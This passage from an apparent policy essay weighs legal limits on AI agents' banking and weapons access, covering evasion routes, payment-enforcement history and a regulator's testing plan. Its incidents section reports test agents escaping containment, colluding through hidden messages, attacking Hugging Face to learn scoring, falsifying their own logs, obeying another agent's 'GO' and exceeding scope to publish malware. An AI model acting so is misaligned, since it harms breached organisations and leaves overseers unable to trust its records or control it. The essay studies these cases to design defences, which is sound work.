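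The argument from speed is much weaker for choosing targets on the ground. Kahn and colleagues report that the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, let 20 people match the output of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The army can decide how much of the saved time to give the officer who approves the strike. If the law reserved ten minutes for the officer to review each target, the army would still be faster than before it had the software.

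## Ways around the limit and how to close them

If a bank refuses an AI agent, the agent or whoever runs it may look for another route to money, such as a helper with a bank account, a company, a cryptocurrency wallet, a bank in a country with weaker rules, or a break-in. Someone can also run an open-weight model at home, where no developer can see what it does. Most of these routes still pass through a gatekeeper, though each will miss some cases.

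### Helpers and companies

The simplest way for an agent to pay without an account is to have a person do it. The person's bank sees only a customer paying from her own phone. Banks already look for "money mules", people who pass on stolen money for a share of it, by watching for accounts where money arrives and leaves almost at once. Those checks should catch some people who regularly make payments for an agent, but they will miss someone who pays a single bill.

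The law can also cover the helper. In the United States, anyone who transmits money for others as a business has to register with the Treasury, and a legislature could make clear that this requirement applies when the instructions come from software. But a helper who thinks he is working for a person has no reason to register or report anything.

A company can hold an account in its own name, and if its only director approves whatever an AI agent recommends, the agent runs the company in practice. US banks generally have to identify a person who controls each company customer and anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company. A federal register of owners might have helped banks do this, but the Treasury exempted US companies from reporting to it in March 2025.

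A real director with a real passport passes these checks. A bank could also ask who or what will give instructions on the account, and close the account if the answer turned out to be false. That would catch some careless or dishonest directors, but not one who sincerely believes he makes the decisions yet never refuses what the AI proposes.

### Cryptocurrency

Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, so the gatekeepers are the companies that people use to get money in and out. These are exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and stablecoin issuers, which sell and buy back tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

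The main US law on stablecoins is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It makes issuers follow the same kind of anti-money-laundering rules as banks, including identity checks on their own customers. Issuers must also be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it, even if the tokens are in a private wallet. This makes a stablecoin easier to control than bitcoin, which has no issuer.

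A freeze order has to identify the tokens or accounts it covers, so someone must first notice the payment and trace it. An agent can move the tokens again in seconds. The issuer also checks the identity of only those who deal with it directly, not later recipients of its tokens.

The European Union puts more of the duty on exchanges and similar firms. Since the end of 2024 they have had to send the names of the payer and recipient with every transfer between firms, however small. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from her own private wallet, the firm must check that she controls it. From July 2027 these firms may not keep anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide who paid whom.

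If a legislature caps what agents can do at banks but not at cryptocurrency exchanges, agents will move to the exchanges, so the same caps should apply to both. An agent could still avoid the caps by earning cryptocurrency and spending it with sellers who accept it, since it would never need an exchange. It could rent a server this way, but it would have more trouble paying for services such as plumbing.

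### Countries with weaker rules

Someone using an AI agent could open an account in a country that doesn't limit AI access to banking. But to pay someone in the United States, the foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank or membership in a card network, and the American bank or the network can cut it off.

Losing access to accounts at American banks can destroy a foreign bank. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, of large-scale money laundering and proposed to bar it from holding such accounts. Within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. A threat this severe suits a bank that builds its business on evasion, but a regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as the fines that card networks charge, for a bank that only missed a few AI agents.

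American and European gatekeepers can't stop payments that stay inside the other country. If an agent there hires local people and pays them in local currency, those gatekeepers never see the payments.

### Open-weight models

A limit that depends on developers fails once people can download a model capable enough to get around it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had almost no safeguards to remove, and it refused none of the cyberattack tasks that evaluators set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

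Regulators have some time to prepare, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. If AISI's range applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, open-weight models would match them between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns that open-weight developers may not repeat the latest jumps in ability.

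Attacks are also much cheaper with some models than with others. One long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If a bank takes a month to install updates, attackers have most of that month to exploit the flaws.

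A bank's limits on an account still apply when an open-weight model uses the account, and companies that rent out computing power could check who their larger customers are. Neither measure covers someone who runs a model on their own computer and uses it to break into someone else's computer.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Three outside researchers, from Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, spent six days at the company to find out what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than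 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Anthropic then searched records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes fairly basic attacks that used openings such as weak passwords.

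In one of these incidents, a lack of money slowed a model down but did not stop it. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious software package, which required an email address. It needed a phone number to register one, and tried to pay for the number with payment credentials and cryptocurrency, but failed to get any money. It then found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

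#### Lessons for a legal limit

A law forbidding people to give agents credentials would not have kept these agents out. One OpenAI agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. A bank that checks only whether a login is valid will accept a stolen one, so its caps and payee lists have to apply to every login, including those it believes belong to people.

Telling an agent to respect a limit is not much better. In a replay of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

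The bank should also keep its own records, because an agent may have edited the log that its operator gives a regulator. OpenAI's agents studied how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

An agent may also take its approval from another agent instead of a person. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A bank that requires human approval has to receive it through a channel that agents can't write to.

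None of the published accounts describes an agent taking money from a bank or reaching a weapon. The companies had told the models to attack something and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. A large bank is probably a harder target, and it can hold a suspicious payment after a break-in. A launch circuit with a hand-operated switch would not respond to a stolen password.

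Smaller firms have less reason to feel secure. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. A small payment company may have old systems, slow updates, needless internet connections and weak access controls, all of which intelligence and security agencies from the Five Eyes countries expect AI to exploit, according to CyberScoop.

Fixing these would help, but better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A bank therefore has to limit what an intruder can do once inside. If no single login can both change a payee list and pay the new payee on the same day, a stolen login is much less useful to an intruder.

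### The same routes to a weapon

Weapons have other gatekeepers, and some of them already control who can buy what.

| Route | Who could still stop it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts for the system | A second officer whose agreement the launch requires | Two officers who trust the same false information |
| A company buys the parts | Arms licensing authorities and explosives suppliers | Parts with ordinary uses, such as cameras and motors |
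| A country has weaker rules | Export control officials in the countries that make the parts | Countries and militias that make their own |
| An open-weight model runs on the weapon | Suppliers of explosives, since nobody controls the model | Drones built from commercial parts and stolen munitions |
| The system breaks in | A hand-operated switch in the launch circuit | Altered sensor data that persuades someone to use the switch |

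Cryptocurrency isn't in the table because it changes only how a buyer pays. A supplier that must see a licence before selling explosives can refuse a buyer who has none, however they pay.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

The best evidence that a payment limit can work comes from a study of spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and bought some of the drugs, fake watches and pirated software it advertised. They traced 76 purchases to the banks that had taken the payments for the sellers. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

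The spammers also needed web addresses and servers, but these were easy to replace, and a new web address could cost less than a dollar. Setting up a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers.

Card networks and brand owners soon began to act on this. An investigator would buy something from a site, find out which bank had taken the money, and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 groups of sellers over two years and recorded what happened after each one stopped using a payment account.

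| What happened next | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

On these figures, complaints mostly made sellers change banks. They seem to have put hardly any sellers out of business who would not have stopped anyway. But changing banks was expensive, because the old bank could keep the money it had held back to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

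Pirated software was different. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about every seller it could find, then about each new account they opened. Later purchases failed in 6 of the 16 cases where a software seller's account drew a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 where it didn't. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. One group told its marketers that its bank had stopped working and that the group was closing while it looked for another. A forum member wrote that all the programmes selling software had closed. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success.

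The drug sellers adapted better. Some asked new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, but one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders then went through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 close to 90% of the drug payments carried the right category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a wrong one. A rule that makes banks refuse payments labelled "AI agent" would give people the same reason to mislabel them.

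McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing a few accounts only raises sellers' costs, and that putting sellers out of business requires persistently pursuing every account. A regulator could do that to a company that sells illegal payment agents to the public, because such a company has to take money from thousands of ordinary customers, most of whom want to pay by card.

Blocking payments would be much harder against a single agent that needs $200 for a server. The agent can use any payment method that at least one seller accepts, and more sellers accept cryptocurrency now than in 2012. The spammers depended on three banks because most others didn't want their business, but the agent's payment looks like any other, so any bank in the country might process it unknowingly.

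### The ban on payments for online gambling

Congress used banks in a similar way against online gambling. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 bars gambling businesses from accepting most kinds of payment for illegal online bets. It also required regulators to write rules making payment companies identify and block these payments. Banks had to follow the rules from June 2010.

Companies that cared about their legal position responded to the Act immediately. PartyGaming, which was listed on the London stock exchange and ran the largest poker site, stopped taking American players' money when the president signed the Act. Other sites stayed and took over much of the business. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest of these sites, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases from invented online shops and had persuaded a few small,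 struggling banks to process payments. PokerStars settled the government's civil case in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The payment rule quickly removed the cautious companies, but it took criminal charges five years later to remove the others. Even then, Americans could find foreign sites that would take their bets, and some of these sites now accept cryptocurrency.

The Act also stopped legal payments. It didn't define which bets were unlawful, leaving that to other state and federal laws. Banks found it easier to block every payment with a gambling code. When New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, many players' cards still didn't work. Payment companies have also closed the accounts of people who sell legal sexual content. Customers with lawful AI agents could expect the same treatment unless the law gave them a way to challenge a refusal.

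For bank transfers and cheques, the gambling rules put most of the duty on the gambling business's bank and largely exempt the player's bank, which sees only a payment to a company it may never have heard of. This approach is worth copying for agents. A limit could put extra duties on the bank or exchange that serves a company operating agents, because that institution can ask what the company does.

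### A test plan for a regulator

A regulator can measure how well a limit works by its leakage, the share of forbidden payments that get through. To measure leakage, the regulator needs authorised testers, reports of real incidents, and a way to combine the test results with those reports.

#### Authorised attempts

The testers would use the regulator's money to attempt forbidden payments through test accounts at real banks and exchanges. A few senior people at each bank would know about the programme, but the staff and software being tested would have no information about which payments belonged to it. The law would have to protect the testers from prosecution for the attempts it authorised.

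Testers would need many different names, devices and addresses. According to McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, investigators who bought counterfeit goods learned this when the sellers' payment processors began to recognise and block them, and to share blacklists. A bank that wanted a good score could be strict only with customers who looked like testers.

The tests could also cause the harm they are meant to prevent, since all the break-ins described above began as security tests. People can make most of the test attempts themselves instead of using an AI agent, because the bank's cap should stop a forbidden payment whoever sends it. When testers use an AI agent, they should list the systems it may access, check for stray internet connections before it starts, and watch it while it runs. Armies should test with dummy warheads and disconnected launch circuits.

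Suppose the testers make 100 attempts by each of three routes. The figures are invented.

| Route | Attempts | Got through | Amount each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a customer's login | 100 | 10 | £500 | £5,000 |
| An agent directs a company's account | 100 | 4 | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| An agent uses an exchange | 100 | 6 | £2,000 | £12,000 |

Overall, 20 of 300 attempts got around the limit, or about 7%. Attempts through customers' logins succeed most often, but 82% of the money is lost through company accounts, so the regulator should probably deal with those first. It should also test company accounts more, because four successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

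#### Incident reports

Banks, exchanges, operators and developers should all have to report forbidden payments and break-ins, including failed attempts, to one body. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents on 20 July. A body that received reports from both could have checked whether they described the same incident.

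Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July. A duty to report outside the company within, say, 72 hours would make it less likely that an early sign seen by one team is missed by others.

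Companies can miss incidents even when they look for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. A fourth was in records that also showed internet access but that the search had missed. Anthropic also found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have relied on that reasoning and classified the target as simulated.

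Serious incidents therefore need outside investigators. METR says these investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI by invitation, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have this concern, because they wouldn't depend on invitations.

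#### Estimating what nobody noticed

Incident reports include only detected attempts, but the test results can help estimate the rest. In the example, the banks and exchanges stopped 280 of the 300 test attempts, or about 93%. If they also reported stopping 560 real forbidden payments in the same period, there would have been about 600 real attempts, of which about 40 got through.

This assumes that real evaders are as easy to catch as the testers, which is probably too optimistic. The regulator could check by taking a random sample of completed payments and asking the customers whether an agent made them. Some customers would lie or not know, but if the sample suggested thousands of agent payments above the cap and the calculation suggested 40, the testers would be missing routes that real evaders use.

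The EU already requires its most important financial firms to undergo simulated hacking attacks on their live systems, generally every three years. That is too slow for AI agents, because models that anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed models. Testing every six months, and again whenever a much stronger open-weight model is released, would be closer to the right pace. If a route leaks more than the regulator allows, the bank should have to lower the cap on that route until it passes a retest.
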